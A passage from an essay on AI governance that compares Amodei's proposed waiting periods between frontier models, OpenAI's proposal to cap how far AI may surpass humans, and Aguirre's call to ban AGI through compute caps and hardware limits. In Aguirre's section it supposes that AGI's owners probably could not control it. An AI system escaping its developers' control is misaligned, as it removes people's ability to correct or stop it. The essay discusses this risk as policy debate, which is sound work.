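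The length of the wait matters most if AI becomes able to build its successor quickly. If that took ten days, there could be about 36 generations of models a year with no waiting period, about 15 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies didn't wait and American ones made no other progress while waiting, two to four 90-day waits would use up that lead.

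OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and to raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. This is closer to keeping options open than to fixing a permanent ceiling. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the companies would set the standards themselves, and that OpenAI didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

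The commentator thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the two companies haven't given the independent evaluators all the promised access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei's plan has met a version of Hanson's objection. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam has a commercial interest in lighter regulation, but his complaint is fair. Still, an agency that could only delay new models would have much less power than Hanson's world government. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding companies liable, so the agency wouldn't be the only check. The danger of officials misusing their power would grow if the agency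 could exempt the government's own models.

### Not building AGI

Some people think a slowdown is the wrong remedy. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that nobody should build AGI on the present path, because its owners probably couldn't control it, and would use it to concentrate power if they could. By AGI Aguirre means a system that matches or exceeds the best humans in autonomy, generality and intelligence together. He would allow "Tool AI", which may be very strong in one or two of these but stays under human control.

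He would enforce the limit mainly through computing power. Governments would require developers to report how much they used, and set hard caps on the amount used to train a model and to run it. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so they could build the limits into the hardware. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also be strictly liable for any harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

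If it worked, this ban would remove the technology on which most of the lock-in argument depends, and keep more options open than any of MacAskill's measures. But it would delay or forgo any benefits that only AGI could provide, and the caps might not hold. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing, so governments would have to keep lowering the caps, and cheaper chips would make it easier to exceed them in secret. Amodei, whose company sells the systems that a ban would stop, calls even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely.

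Aguirre doesn't want the ban to be permanent in every case. He thinks humanity as a whole might eventually choose to build more powerful systems, once it knows how to do so safely. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The law would bind only the United States, and a later Congress could repeal it.

A world with only Tool AI might still be at risk of lock-in. A government could use narrow systems to recognise faces, read messages and fly armed drones, so people who accepted Aguirre's ban would still need rules about who may use the tools.
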